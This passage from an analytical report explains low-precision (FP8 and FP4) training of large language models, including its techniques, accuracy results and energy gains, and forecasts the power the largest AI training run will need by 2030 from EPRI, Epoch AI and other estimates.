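| FP4 (E2M1) | 1 / 2 / 1 | 6 | 13% | 6 |

FP4 can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 and their negatives. For example, rounding 5 to 4 or 6 creates an error of 20%.

### Why fewer bits save energy

To multiply two floating-point numbers, a chip adds the exponents and multiplies the mantissas. The addition takes little circuitry, but the multiplication combines every bit of one mantissa with every bit of the other, as in long multiplication. BF16 has 8 significant bits (7 stored, plus an implicit leading 1), so it needs 8 × 8 = 64 one-bit products. FP8 in its E4M3 version has 4 significant bits and needs 16 products, and FP4 has 2 and needs 4. Halving the significant bits therefore cuts this part of the circuit by three-quarters, in line with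 Ho and colleagues' assumption that a multiplier's transistor count grows with the square of the number of bits. The circuits that add up the products shrink less, because they keep more digits.

The energy for moving data falls only in proportion to the number of bits, so reading a number from memory takes 80 picojoules at 16 bits, 40 at 8 and 20 at 4. This saving probably matters more than the saving from smaller multipliers, since arithmetic accounts for only about a fifth of an H100's energy.

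Chipmakers use the savings to get more operations from the same power. The table gives peak speeds for the two versions of Nvidia's Blackwell chip sold in racks. The first three rows are from Epoch AI. The last two are the BF16 speeds multiplied by the factors in *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), an Nvidia paper on 4-bit training.

| Format | GB200 (10¹² FLOP per second) | GB300 (10¹² FLOP per second) |
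|---|---|---|
| FP32, general-purpose cores | 90 | 80 |
| TF32 (19 bits), matrix units | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| BF16, matrix units | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| FP8, matrix units | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| FP4, matrix units | 10,000 | 15,000 |

A chip has one power rating for all formats, so its peak FLOP per watt rises by the same multiples as its peak speed. Actual power draw may differ between formats, and Nvidia's paper gives speeds but no energy measurements. The chips also support 6-bit arithmetic, which runs no faster than 8-bit.

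The gains are larger on Rubin. Compared with its 16-bit speed, it is about 4.4 times as fast at 8 bits and nearly 9 times as fast at 4 bits, based on ratios reported by Chu and colleagues. Some other published ratios are inflated. Epoch AI puts the H100 at 59 times as fast with 8-bit integers as with FP32, but that figure appears to use the "sparse" speed, and the dense ratio is about 30.

### How developers keep training stable

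Most of the computation in training is matrix multiplication in the model's linear layers. Each layer needs three multiplications. The first computes the layer's output from its input and its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The other two compute gradients, which show how the model's error would change with the layer's input and with its weights. Low-precision training rounds the inputs of these multiplications to FP8 or FP4 and leaves most other steps at 16 or 32 bits.

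The numbers first have to fit the format's range. The software multiplies a group of numbers by a factor that brings the largest to the format's maximum, rounds them, and later divides by the same factor. For example, if a group contains 0.9, 0.04, −0.03 and 0.011, a factor of 6.67 brings 0.9 up to FP4's maximum of 6. The other three become 0.27, −0.2 and 0.07, which round to 0.5, 0 and 0. Division then gives 0.9, 0.075, 0 and 0, so scaling to fit the one large number loses most of the information in the other three. With their own factor of 150, the three small numbers would come back as 0.04, −0.027 and 0.01.

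Smaller groups therefore lose less. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained in FP8 with one scaling factor for every 128 activations (the numbers passed between layers) and one for every 128 × 128 block of weights. MXFP4, an industry standard for 4-bit numbers, uses blocks of 32, and Nvidia's NVFP4 uses blocks of 16. MXFP4's factors must be powers of two, so a block's largest value, once scaled, can fall well short of 6 and leave the top of the range unused. NVFP4 stores each factor as an FP8 number, which fits more closely, and adds an FP32 factor for the whole matrix. Including the factors, NVFP4 takes 4.5 bits per number.

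Nvidia also uses a random Hadamard transform to spread out large values before rounding. The transform replaces 16 numbers with 16 different sums and differences of them, so one large value becomes several moderate ones. Applying the same transform to both matrices leaves their product unchanged.

Adding up the products requires more digits than multiplying them. A sum of ones in BF16 stops growing at 256, because the next value the format can hold is 258 and 257 rounds back down. Chips therefore accumulate sums in a longer format, but it isn't always long enough. According to *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the FP8 units of the H800, a version of the H100 for China, kept only about 14 bits of each sum. In a test with 4,096 products per sum, the error reached nearly 2%. DeepSeek therefore moved the partial sums to full FP32 registers after every 128 products.

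Weights have a similar problem, because each training step changes them very little. The next BF16 value above 1 is 1.0078, so rounding would erase an update of 0.0001 to a weight of 1 every time. The software therefore keeps a master copy of the weights in FP32, applies the updates there, and makes a new low-precision copy for the multiplications.

Some parts of the model stay at 16 bits or more. DeepSeek kept the embeddings (which turn tokens into numbers), the output layer, normalisation, the attention calculation and the gating that sends each token to a part of the model at this higher precision. FP4 requires more exceptions. In Nvidia's tests, training diverged (the error grew instead of shrinking) when every linear layer was in FP4. The last few layers caused the divergence, and Nvidia recommends keeping about 15% of the network at higher precision, mostly near the end.

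Rounding to the nearest value can also push gradients in the same direction step after step. Stochastic rounding prevents this by choosing between the two neighbouring values at random, with the nearer one more likely. In FP4, 5.3 becomes 6 with probability 0.65 and 4 with probability 0.35, so the average is 0.65 × 6 + 0.35 × 4 = 5.3. *Stable FP4 Training via Transposition-Invariant Block Quantization* (2026) writes the condition that the average rounded value equals the original as E[round(x)] = x. Nvidia uses stochastic rounding only for gradients and rounds weights and activations to the nearest value.

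Researchers disagree about which of these measures matter most. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) removes them one at a time from an improved version of Nvidia's method. With all of them in place, the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, is 0.59% above that of a BF16 model. The gap grows to 0.66% without stochastic rounding, 0.73% without Hadamard transforms and 0.91% without the high-precision final layers. In *Pretraining large language models with MXFP4 on Native FP4 Hardware*, Cim, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model in MXFP4 and traced most of the trouble to the multiplication that produces weight gradients. A fixed Hadamard transform stabilised training, but neither stochastic rounding nor randomised Hadamard transforms did. This result may not carry over to NVFP4, which uses smaller blocks than MXFP4.

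### Results at 8 bits

DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, was the first large open model trained in FP8. It has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active per token. DeepSeek compared FP8 with 16-bit (BF16) training only on two smaller models, for about a trillion tokens. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) gives their sizes as 16 billion and 230 billion parameters. The FP8 loss stayed within 0.25% of the BF16 loss, a difference DeepSeek considers within the normal randomness of training.

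*Nemotron-H* (2025) describes a 56-billion-parameter model that Nvidia trained on 20 trillion tokens using a much simpler FP8 method than DeepSeek's, with one scaling factor per matrix. All linear layers ran in FP8 except the first four and the last four. This result weakens the argument, made a few months earlier in *To FP8 and Back Again* (2024), that DeepSeek would not have written its own low-level code if earlier FP8 methods had been stable enough to save money.

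Nvidia's evidence on accuracy again comes from smaller models. In paired FP8 and BF16 runs, the loss gap was typically below 0.1%, though it widened in the last quarter of training, perhaps because the smallest gradient updates rounded to zero. On benchmark tasks, an 8-billion-parameter model trained in FP8 on 15 trillion tokens matched or beat its BF16 counterpart. Nvidia warns that results from models with fewer than 8 billion parameters did not generalise. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) reports that the company later trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 20 trillion tokens with DeepSeek's method and saw no instability.

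### Results at 4 bits

The loss gap is larger in FP4. Nvidia's first long test trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens in NVFP4, with 16% of the linear layers in BF16. Its loss was less than 1% higher than an FP8 version's for most of the run and slightly more than 1.5% higher at the end. Scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, were almost the same, at 62.58% for NVFP4 and 62.62% for FP8, but the coding average was 56.7% for NVFP4, down from 59.5% for FP8. Nvidia suspects the drop came from noise in the coding tests.

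In 2026 Nvidia used NVFP4 to train full-size products. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a model with 120 billion parameters (12 billion active), trained on 25 trillion tokens. Nvidia kept the final 15% of the network, the attention layers, and several smaller parts in BF16. By the end of training, 7% of all parameters had weight gradients of zero. In a smaller model, FP4 produced about three times as many zero gradients as BF16 because it rounded very small gradients to zero. This seems to have done little damage. When Nvidia switched a copy of the model to 8 bits after 19 trillion tokens, the loss improved but accuracy on tasks did not.

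*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes the largest published FP4 run, which trained a model with 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them active, on 20 trillion tokens. At three points, Nvidia branched off a copy, trained it in BF16 for 74 billion tokens, and compared the losses. The gap averaged less than 0.4%. That may understate how much FP4 raises the loss, because each copy started from weights already trained in 4-bit for trillions of tokens. The smallest gap, 0.03%, is not evidence of FP4's accuracy, because the run was going wrong at that point and the BF16 copy went wrong in the same way. The copy's failure does suggest that 4-bit arithmetic was not what kept the problem going.

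*What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) compared 4-bit methods with full BF16 runs of a trillion tokens. Its best combination replaces stochastic rounding with another unbiased method that adds less noise. Even so, an 8-billion-parameter model diverged after 300 billion tokens when every linear layer was in FP4. Methods that looked best early in training often fell behind later, and the ranking did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens. Shorter experiments are therefore hard to interpret. One of these is in *Full-Stack FP4* (2026), which extends FP4 to the attention calculation and the optimiser (the part that updates the weights). A 3-billion-parameter model trained this way ended with a gap of 0.84%, but after only 64 billion tokens.

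| Model | Parameters (active) | Tokens | Format | Loss gap | Linear layers at higher precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 bn (37 bn) | 14.8 trn | FP8 | below 0.25%, on smaller models | expert gating, output layer |
| Nemotron-H | 56 bn | 20 trn | FP8 | typically below 0.1%, on smaller models | first four and last four |
| Nvidia's test model | 12 bn | 10 trn | NVFP4 | up to about 1.5%, against FP8 | 16% |
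| Nemotron 3 Super | 120 bn (12 bn) | 25 trn | NVFP4 | – | final 15% of the network and others |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 550 bn (55 bn) | 20 trn | NVFP4 | below 0.4%, against short BF16 branches | final 15% of the network and others |
| Agrusa and colleagues | 8 bn | 1 trn | NVFP4 | below 1.2% | final 15% of the network |
| Agrusa and colleagues | 30 bn (3 bn) | 1 trn | NVFP4 | below 0.81% | final 15% of the network |

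None of these runs is close to the frontier in size. Training takes about six FLOP per active parameter per token, so Nemotron 3 Ultra took 6 × 55 billion × 20 trillion = 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the FP8 run of Nemotron-H took about the same. Grok 4 took roughly 75 times as much. FP8 is probably safe to use at that scale, since Nvidia describes it as widely adopted, though the companies with the largest runs no longer publish their methods. It is less certain that FP4 is safe at that scale.

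### Scaling laws for precision

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and training data. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, added the number of bits, P. They trained 465 small models at 3 to 16 bits and found that low precision acts like a loss of parameters:

**loss = A × N_eff^(−α) + B × D^(−β) + E**

**N_eff = N × (1 − e^(−P/γ))³**

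N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. The formula uses a cube because weights, activations and stored attention values each lose some precision. Training compute is proportional to N × D × P, assuming that an operation with half the bits takes half the compute.

For a given amount of data, the best precision P gives the largest effective parameter count per unit of compute, so it maximises (1 − e^(−P/γ))³ / P. This expression does not contain N, so the best precision does not depend on the size of the run. The maximum is at P = 1.9γ. Kumar and colleagues put the optimum at 7–8 bits, which implies that γ is about 3.9. With that value, a model's effective parameter count is 95% of its actual count at 16 bits, 66% at 8 bits, 26% at 4 bits and 15% at 3 bits. They concluded that 16 bits is wasteful, and that the move to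 lower precision may have to stop before going below 4 bits, because models would need to be more than four times as large to compensate.

Lower precision raised the loss much less in the later experiments than this law predicts. Combining the law with the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted in 2022 for their "Chinchilla" scaling law gives a rough prediction of the gap. For an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens, the predicted loss gap between FP8 and BF16 is about 1.2%, while Nvidia typically saw less than 0.1%. For the 12-billion-parameter model, the predicted gap between FP4 and FP8 is 3.3%, about twice the largest gap Nvidia observed. Leaving 16% of the layers in BF16 explains some of that difference. The rest probably comes from better methods, because Kumar and colleagues fitted their law to integer formats, without the fine-grained scaling that later made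 FP4 workable. The largest models they used to check it had 1.7 billion parameters and were trained on 26 billion tokens.

*Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) also reports large deviations from the law at low precision and replaces P with separate terms for exponent bits, mantissa bits and block size. Its formula implies that, past some limit, training on more tokens makes a low-precision model worse. The limit is higher for larger models and smaller blocks. Nemotron 3 Super was trained on about 2,000 tokens per active parameter without obviously reaching the limit, although the growing number of zero gradients may be an early sign of it.

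The law of Kumar and colleagues does correctly predict that the penalty for low precision shrinks as models grow, because its parameter term shrinks. This is encouraging for frontier runs. *Rethinking Shrinkage Bias in LLM FP4 Pretraining* (2026) finds that the fitted gap between FP4 and BF16 falls as compute rises in models with 10 to 324 million parameters. The pattern is less clear in its longer runs, where the gaps are 0.97%, 1.85% and 1.39% at 1.5, 7.9 and 124 billion parameters, but the smallest of those models has a different architecture from the other two.

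The optimum of 7–8 bits also depends on how long an operation takes at each precision. On a GB300, a 4-bit operation takes a third of the time of an 8-bit one, rather than half. At that speed, even the law's pessimistic figures favour 4 bits, which keep 26% of the parameters' value in a third of the time that 8 bits take to keep 66%.

### Why a doubling yields less

Peak speed overstates the gain because low precision speeds up only part of the work. If a share f of the running time goes to operations that become s times as fast, then

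**overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)**

Suppose, for illustration, that the linear layers take 80% of the time in a BF16 run. Moving all of them to FP8 gives a speed-up of 1 / (0.2 + 0.4) = 1.67. Moving them to FP4 on a GB200, with 15% of their work left in BF16, gives 1 / (0.2 + 0.12 + 0.17) = 2.04. The step from FP8 to FP4 would then add only 22%, or 38% on a GB300, which has faster FP4. Kumar and colleagues also note that halving the precision usually yields less than a doubling in speed. Since a chip draws nearly full power while it waits, the energy savings would be roughly proportional to the time savings.

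Communication between chips limits the gain further. Training DeepSeek-V3 involved about as much communication time as computation time, so DeepSeek ran the two at once to keep communication from slowing training. This works only if computation takes at least as long as communication, so faster arithmetic alone would have left chips idle while data moved between them. DeepSeek therefore also compressed some of the traffic to FP8, but kept the rest in BF16 to protect accuracy.

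Making up for a higher loss also takes more compute. By the Chinchilla formula, the 12-billion-parameter model would need about 50% more parameters, and therefore about 50% more compute, to close a 1% gap. Closing a 0.4% gap would take 17% more. Judged by loss alone, a 1% gap would cancel the whole advantage of FP4 over FP8 in the example above. The benchmark results suggest that the real penalty is smaller, and Nvidia found that switching to BF16 for the last part of training removes much of the gap. Still, the net gain from FP4 is probably well below a doubling. Nvidia's 2025 paper focuses on the training method and mostly leaves out running speed, so it does not settle how large the gain is.

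Developers also have few reductions in precision left to make. A developer still training in BF16 can move to FP8 and then to FP4, but one already using FP8 can only move to FP4. Blackwell's matrix units support no format below 4 bits, and a 2-bit format could represent at most four values.

### Converting a one-time gain into a yearly rate

Analysts forecast power use with a yearly rate of efficiency growth, so they spread the one-time gain over the forecast period. A G-fold gain over T years adds G^(1/T) − 1 a year, so one doubling over five years adds 2^(1/5) − 1 = 14.9% a year.

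Gains from lower precision multiply the gains at fixed precision. If efficiency at fixed precision grows 33% a year, adding one doubling over five years gives 1.33 × 1.149 = 1.53, or growth of 53% a year. That increase almost exactly matches the gap between the low and high ends of EPRI's assumed range of 33–52% a year, which includes expected gains from lower precision.

| Gain from precision over five years | Added per year | Total growth, starting from 33% |
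|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times | 4.6% | 39% |
| 1.5 times | 8.4% | 44% |
| 2 times | 14.9% | 53% |
| 4 times | 32% | 75% |

A full doubling is reasonable for a developer moving from BF16 to FP4, even after the losses described above. The first two rows are more realistic for a developer that already trains in FP8.

The adjustment is valid only if the underlying trend compares chips at the same precision. That appears to be true of Rahman's 40% trend, but probably not of Google's 53% a year. If it isn't, raising Google's rate by another 15% would count the same doubling twice.

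From Nvidia's A100 to its Rubin chip, computation per watt grows 14–19% a year when both run at 16 bits. With the A100 still at 16 bits, the rate rises to 46–52% if Rubin runs at 8 bits and 64–71% if it runs at 4. These higher rates include the gain from changing formats, so they cannot continue once developers have reached 4 bits.

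## How much power will the largest training run need in 2030?

Published forecasts of the power needed for the largest training run in 2030 range from 4 to 16 GW, compared with 100–150 MW in early 2025. The range is wide because small differences in annual growth compound. After five years, power that grows 2.9 times a year is four times as high as power that grows 2.2 times a year.

### The growth model

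In the formula for power draw, more training compute raises the power, while longer runs and more efficient chips lower it. If utilisation and the overhead factor stay the same, the yearly growth factors follow the same pattern:

**growth in power = growth in training compute / (growth in efficiency × growth in duration)**

EPRI used this model for its August 2025 forecast. The model fits past growth reasonably well. With compute growing by a factor of 4 a year, efficiency by 1.4 and training duration by 1.26, power should grow by a factor of 4 / (1.4 × 1.26) = 2.27 a year. The power draw of the largest runs, estimated from their hardware, has grown by a factor of about 2.2 a year since 2018.

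EPRI assumes that through 2030 training compute will keep growing at its past rate, energy efficiency will improve faster than its past trend because of lower precision, and training runs will lengthen more slowly than before.

| Input | Past growth per year | Assumed growth per year to 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 4.2 times | 4.2 times (3.6–4.9) |
| Efficiency | 1.26–1.40 times | 1.33–1.52 times |
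| Duration | 1.26–1.50 times | 1.10–1.20 times |

With compute growing by a factor of 4.2 a year, the most favorable values for efficiency and training duration imply that power demand grows by a factor of 4.2 / (1.52 × 1.20) = 2.3 a year. The least favorable values imply 4.2 / (1.33 × 1.10) = 2.9. EPRI also allowed for uncertainty in compute growth by repeatedly drawing random values for all three inputs. The median result was 2.6, and 80% of the results fell between 2.2 and 2.9.

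Epoch AI did not model in detail whether anyone could supply this much power, so its forecast shows how much developers would want if the trends continued.

### From 100 MW to 4–16 GW

The starting point is a trend line through the power draws of the largest runs, which EPRI shifted upwards to represent the single largest run at any time. The line stands at about 80 MW at the start of 2025 and passes 100 MW that spring. Five years of growth from 80 MW give the published range:

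- 80 MW × 2.2⁵ = 80 MW × 51.5 = 4.1 GW
- 80 MW × 2.9⁵ = 80 MW × 205 = 16.4 GW

"By 2030" therefore means the start of 2030. The same growth rates give 1.9–5.7 GW at the start of 2029 and 9–48 GW at the start of 2031, so moving the date by one year changes the estimate about as much as any disagreement about the inputs does.

Data on past training runs use each model's release date, which is months after its training began. A model released in January 2030 after a 200-day run would need its power by mid-2029 at the latest.

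The forecast also depends on its starting value. EPRI estimates that Grok 3 needed about 150 MW, nearly twice the trend line's value. Starting from 150 MW would raise the forecast to 8–31 GW. The trend line is probably the better choice, since one unusually large run is weak evidence about the pace of growth, but it may make the forecast slightly low.

### Three other estimates

A year before the EPRI forecast, Epoch AI made a similar calculation, starting from the 27 MW needed to train Llama 3.1 405B. It expected the largest run of 2030 to use 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 5,000 times as much as Llama. Chips would be 4 times as efficient, switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic would double efficiency again, and runs would last 3 times as long. Together, these changes would divide the power needed by 4 × 2 × 3 = 24. Power would therefore rise 5,000 / 24 = 208 times, to about 6 GW. If compute grows fourfold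 a year, it takes just over six years to grow 5,000-fold, so the largest run would need about 6 GW in autumn 2030.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) uses data on about 500 AI supercomputers, rather than on training runs, and finds that the power needs of the leading ones doubled every 13 months between 2019 and 2025. Extending that trend from xAI's Colossus, which needed about 300 MW in March 2025, gives 9 GW in June 2030. The paper's 90% confidence interval for growth, 1.6–2.2 times a year, would give 3.5 to 19 GW.

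A supercomputer can be much larger than the run it hosts. Pilz and colleagues found that the largest company-owned machines had about ten times the computing speed that the largest runs needed, partly because they rated each machine at its fastest number format. However, their trend includes government machines built for science, which grew more slowly than company-owned ones.

The simplest method is to extend the historical growth in power, 2.2 times a year. This gives 4 GW at the start of 2030, the low end of EPRI's range. Ostrovsky wrote in July 2026 that power per run had roughly doubled every year and that frontier training could need 10 GW by the end of the decade. Doubling Grok 3's 150 MW every year would give about 10 GW at the start of 2031.

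The table puts the estimates on common dates.

| Estimate | Power growth per year | Start of 2030 | Start of 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 | 2.4 times | 3 GW | 7 GW |
| Historical trend (EPRI, low) | 2.2 times | 4 GW | 9 GW |
| Pilz and colleagues | 1.9 times | 7 GW | 13 GW |
| EPRI, median | 2.6 times | 10 GW | 25 GW |
| EPRI, high | 2.9 times | 16 GW | 48 GW |

Epoch AI's data or staff contributed to all of these estimates, so their agreement on several gigawatts is weaker evidence than it looks. The formula for power draw provides a partly separate check. Nvidia's Rubin does about 9 × 10¹² FLOP per joule at 8 bits. Suppose a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP lasts 200 days (1.73 × 10⁷ seconds) with a utilisation of 35% and an overhead factor of 2:

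**(2 × 10²⁹ × 2) / (1.73 × 10⁷ × 0.35 × 9 × 10¹²) = 7.3 GW**

Chips twice as efficient as Rubin would halve this to 3.7 GW. If compute grows from Grok 3 at EPRI's rate of 4.2 times a year, the largest run would be even larger, at about 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP in early 2030. That run would draw 18 GW on Rubin chips and 9 GW on chips twice as efficient.

### Is 33–52% a year right for efficiency?

EPRI's lower figure for efficiency growth, 33% a year, is the average of the two published chip trends, 26% and 40%. Pilz and colleagues found a similar rate, 34% a year (25–43%), when they measured 16-bit computing speed per watt for whole sites, including cooling. Nearly all of that growth came from better chips.

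The higher figure, 52%, adds a doubling of efficiency from 8-bit training. That overstates the gain for developers who already used 8 bits in 2025, since moving to 4 bits probably gains them much less. EPRI describes 33% and 52% as plausible scenarios rather than limits, and efficiency could well grow more slowly than either. If efficiency grew 26% a year, with EPRI's other inputs at their middle values, power would grow 2.9-fold a year.

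### Does compute still grow four- to fivefold a year?

EPRI's figure of 4.2 times a year is the growth trend since 2018. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a statistics page updated in November, gives 5 times a year for frontier language models since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of 4–6 times. By these estimates, growth has not slowed.

However, these trends depend heavily on older models. Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, was still the largest known run in mid-2026. If the record had kept growing 4.2-fold a year since Grok 4's release, it would have reached nearly 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP by December 2026, but no developer has disclosed a run of that size. Estimates are very rough for models whose developers publish little. For example, Epoch AI estimates 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, but labels the figure speculative and considers anything from 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ plausible.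 Public data therefore cannot show whether the trend has continued since mid-2025.

One reason for doubt is that developers have changed how they train models. Until about 2024, nearly all training compute went into pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now follow this with a lot of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as maths problems, receives a score for each attempt, and learns to favour the approaches that scored well. GPT-5 was probably the first of OpenAI's GPT models to use less training compute than its predecessor. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains that OpenAI concentrated on reinforcement learning and applied it to a smaller model.

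A shift like this can slow the growth of total compute, but only temporarily if reinforcement learning keeps growing. Suppose pretraining stays at 100 units while reinforcement learning starts at 10 and quadruples every year. The total rises from 110 to 140, then 260, then 740. It grows by a factor of 1.3 in the first year and 2.8 in the third, and the annual growth factor then approaches 4.

EPRI expects compute to keep growing for similar reasons. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, also improve with more training. Because they are expensive to run, developers have a reason to spend more on training a better model. EPRI adds that there is enough text for pretraining to keep growing for several more years, and that senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic describe pretraining and reasoning training as complementary.

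Larger runs don't always produce much better models, though. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4 had more pretraining data than any earlier model but wasn't markedly better than smaller rivals, possibly because xAI's methods lagged behind. Developers were also spending heavily on experiments to find the right method before committing to a large run.

Spending provides indirect evidence about the period since then. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing by a factor of 4 a year and OpenAI's by a factor of 3, according to Epoch AI's list of publications, *Our latest work*. Computing power per dollar of AI chips has grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year since 2023. These rates imply that the computing power the companies pay for grows by a factor of about 6 a year at Anthropic and 4.5 at OpenAI. Much of that computing power serves users, but this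 growth is enough for training runs to stay on trend if training keeps its share.

That may not last until 2030. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows by a factor of only 2.5 a year, so the leading developers' computing power can grow faster only if they take a larger share of the chips. Epoch AI expects they may hold a much larger share within a few years, after which their growth would depend more directly on total chip production. A single training run uses a small part of the world's chips, so its computing power could outgrow the market for longer.

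Reinforcement learning may also increase the energy used per FLOP. Generating attempts at tasks is inference, which leaves much of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle. If half of a run's FLOP had a utilisation of 20% instead of 40%, the run would need 50% more chip time, and 50% more power to finish in the same number of days. EPRI's model omits this effect because it holds utilisation constant.

### Why runs cannot keep getting longer

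So far, longer training runs have held down power growth. Epoch AI finds that the time spent training frontier language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. Many recent runs lasted around 100 days, and the longest EPRI found for a recent large model lasted 180 days. If a 100-day run in 2025 is the starting point and growth continues at the same rate, runs would last almost 18 months in 2030.

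At some point, a developer does better by waiting. Suppose it wants to release a model on a fixed date and must use the chips and methods available when training starts. If progress makes each day of training G times as valuable every year, starting L years before the release gives up a factor of G^L. The value of the whole run is then proportional to

**L × G^(−L)**

which is highest when L = 1 / ln G. A run that goes on longer than this loses to one that starts later, with better chips and methods, and finishes on the same day.

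EPRI cites a 2022 analysis by Sevilla and colleagues that put the limit on training time at 14–15 months, which corresponds to a G of about 2.3. Epoch AI's update assumes faster progress, with algorithms improving threefold and computing power per dollar growing 1.35-fold each year. This gives G = 3 × 1.35 = 4.05 and L = 1 / ln 4.05 = 0.71 years, or 8.6 months (90% interval 6–14). If training times keep growing at the recent rate, frontier runs will reach this limit around May 2027, though the date could fall between August 2025 and September 2029.

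A run's value changes little near the optimal duration. With G = 4.05, a 100-day run achieves 71% of the maximum value, a 200-day run 97%, and a 15-month run 83%. Developers therefore gain very little by training for more than 200 days, and competition gives them a strong reason to stop sooner. If durations grow 10–20% a year, as EPRI assumes, runs will last about 160–250 days in 2030, just within the newer limit.

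The calculation assumes that progress is smooth and that methods stay fixed once a run has started. Epoch AI believes developers can add new chips during a run, which weakens the case for waiting for a larger cluster. But better algorithms, which account for most of the assumed progress, are harder to adopt partway through.

### Would shorter runs mean larger clusters?

The main weakness of the growth model is that its inputs affect one another. Training compute is the cluster's speed multiplied by the duration of the run, so the duration cancels out:

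**growth in power = growth in cluster speed / growth in efficiency**

If training runs stop getting longer, power demand grows faster only if developers expand their clusters faster to compensate. They could instead accept slower growth in compute.

Training compute has grown 4.2 times a year and run durations 1.4 times, so cluster speed has grown about 3 times a year. The two projections here assume that durations stop growing and efficiency improves 1.42 times a year, the middle of EPRI's range. If cluster speed keeps growing 3 times a year, so does compute, and power grows 3 / 1.42 = 2.1 times a year, reaching 3.4 GW at the start of 2030. If developers keep compute growing 4.2 times a year, power grows 4.2 / 1.42 = 3 times a year and reaches 18 GW.

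EPRI acknowledges the problem, so it presents the historical trend as a separate, more cautious forecast. It argues for treating the growth rate of compute as fixed because that rate has stayed near fourfold a year through large changes in the industry. Technical factors may help keep it there, since a larger run also needs more data and more preliminary experiments. But runs were getting longer during that period, so the stable rate is weak evidence about what will happen once they stop getting longer.

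Construction since the forecast suggests that developers are making up part of the difference. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and that the record for power has doubled every ten months. These rates equal annual growth of 3.3 and 2.3 times. Capacity is growing slightly faster than the old trend of 3 times a year, but much more slowly than the 4.2 times a year needed to replace all of the growth in duration. These data cover only two years and a few sites, many of which also serve users. Still, if training runs grow in line with the largest sites, their power will stay near the bottom of EPRI's range.

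Efficiency poses a similar problem, since developers may use more efficient chips to train larger models instead of drawing less power.

### The case for an earlier slowdown

Data centre construction has gone faster than some forecasters expected around 2024. The largest sites then drew 100–150 MW, and these forecasters thought growth would slow after one more generation of models because the next tenfold increase would require gigawatt sites, which did not exist and would take years to build. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists a site with 1,037 MW of computing equipment in November 2026. EPRI's growth rates imply that the largest run should draw about 390–670 MW by the end of 2026. That site could power such a run, although no developer has confirmed one of that size.

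Others expected the benefits of scale to run out. EPRI cites OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever as saying that the gains from larger pretraining runs had levelled off. Developers shifted their efforts to reinforcement learning, as would be expected if he were right, but the best models kept improving. Epoch AI's index of model capabilities has risen 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 a year for models without reasoning. This is evidence against a general plateau, but it doesn't show that pretraining runs are still growing.

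More recently, Epoch AI has estimated that every tenfold increase in the scale of compute adds about a year to the time needed to plan and build it. At the time of the estimate, OpenAI's stock of compute was worth over $15 billion and growing 2.2 times a year, which would lead to a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Longer lead times would delay that until about 2035. However, the estimate applies to a company's whole stock, and a developer can give a larger share of it to one run, so Epoch AI thinks training runs may still grow fivefold a year for some time. Growth in the record for single-site capacity has not visibly slowed yet.

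Data movement inside the cluster is the least tested limit. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that, with current technology, training runs of up to three months become inefficient above 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP because chips spend more time moving data than computing. That is 40 times the compute used for Grok 4. If the largest run grows 4.2 times a year, it would reach this limit in early 2028. Longer runs and better networks would raise the limit, but beyond it utilisation would fall and each FLOP would need more power.

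Cost may be a stronger constraint. Pilz and colleagues estimate that the leading supercomputer of 2030 would need about $200 billion of hardware, up from $7 billion for Colossus, plus about $90 billion for the building. They consider this possible given the companies' investment plans. But industry-wide spending on AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI believes speeding up chip production much further would require dramatic economic changes.

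Some forecasts have been too high. Anthropic predicted in 2025 that frontier runs would need 5 GW by 2027, spread over several sites. At EPRI's highest growth rate, they would need only about 2 GW at the end of that year.

### How much each assumption matters

The table starts from EPRI's 80 MW at the start of 2025 and uses the middle of its ranges for annual growth, which are 4.2x for compute, 1.42x for efficiency and 1.15x for duration. Each of the other rows changes only the assumptions listed in it. Compute growth has the largest effect and now has the weakest public evidence. The slower growth in the second row is plausible if durations level off and clusters stay on their old trend. On current evidence, 4–9 GW at the start of 2030 seems more likely than the upper half of EPRI's range.

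| Assumption | Power growth per year | Start of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Middle values | 2.6 times | 9 GW |
| Compute grows 3 times a year | 1.8 times | 1.7 GW |
| Compute grows 5 times a year | 3.1 times | 22 GW |
| Efficiency grows 1.26 times a year | 2.9 times | 16 GW |
| Efficiency grows 1.52 times a year | 2.4 times | 6 GW |
| Duration stays constant, compute unaffected | 3.0 times | 18 GW |
| Duration stays constant, compute slows to 3 times a year | 2.1 times | 3.4 GW |
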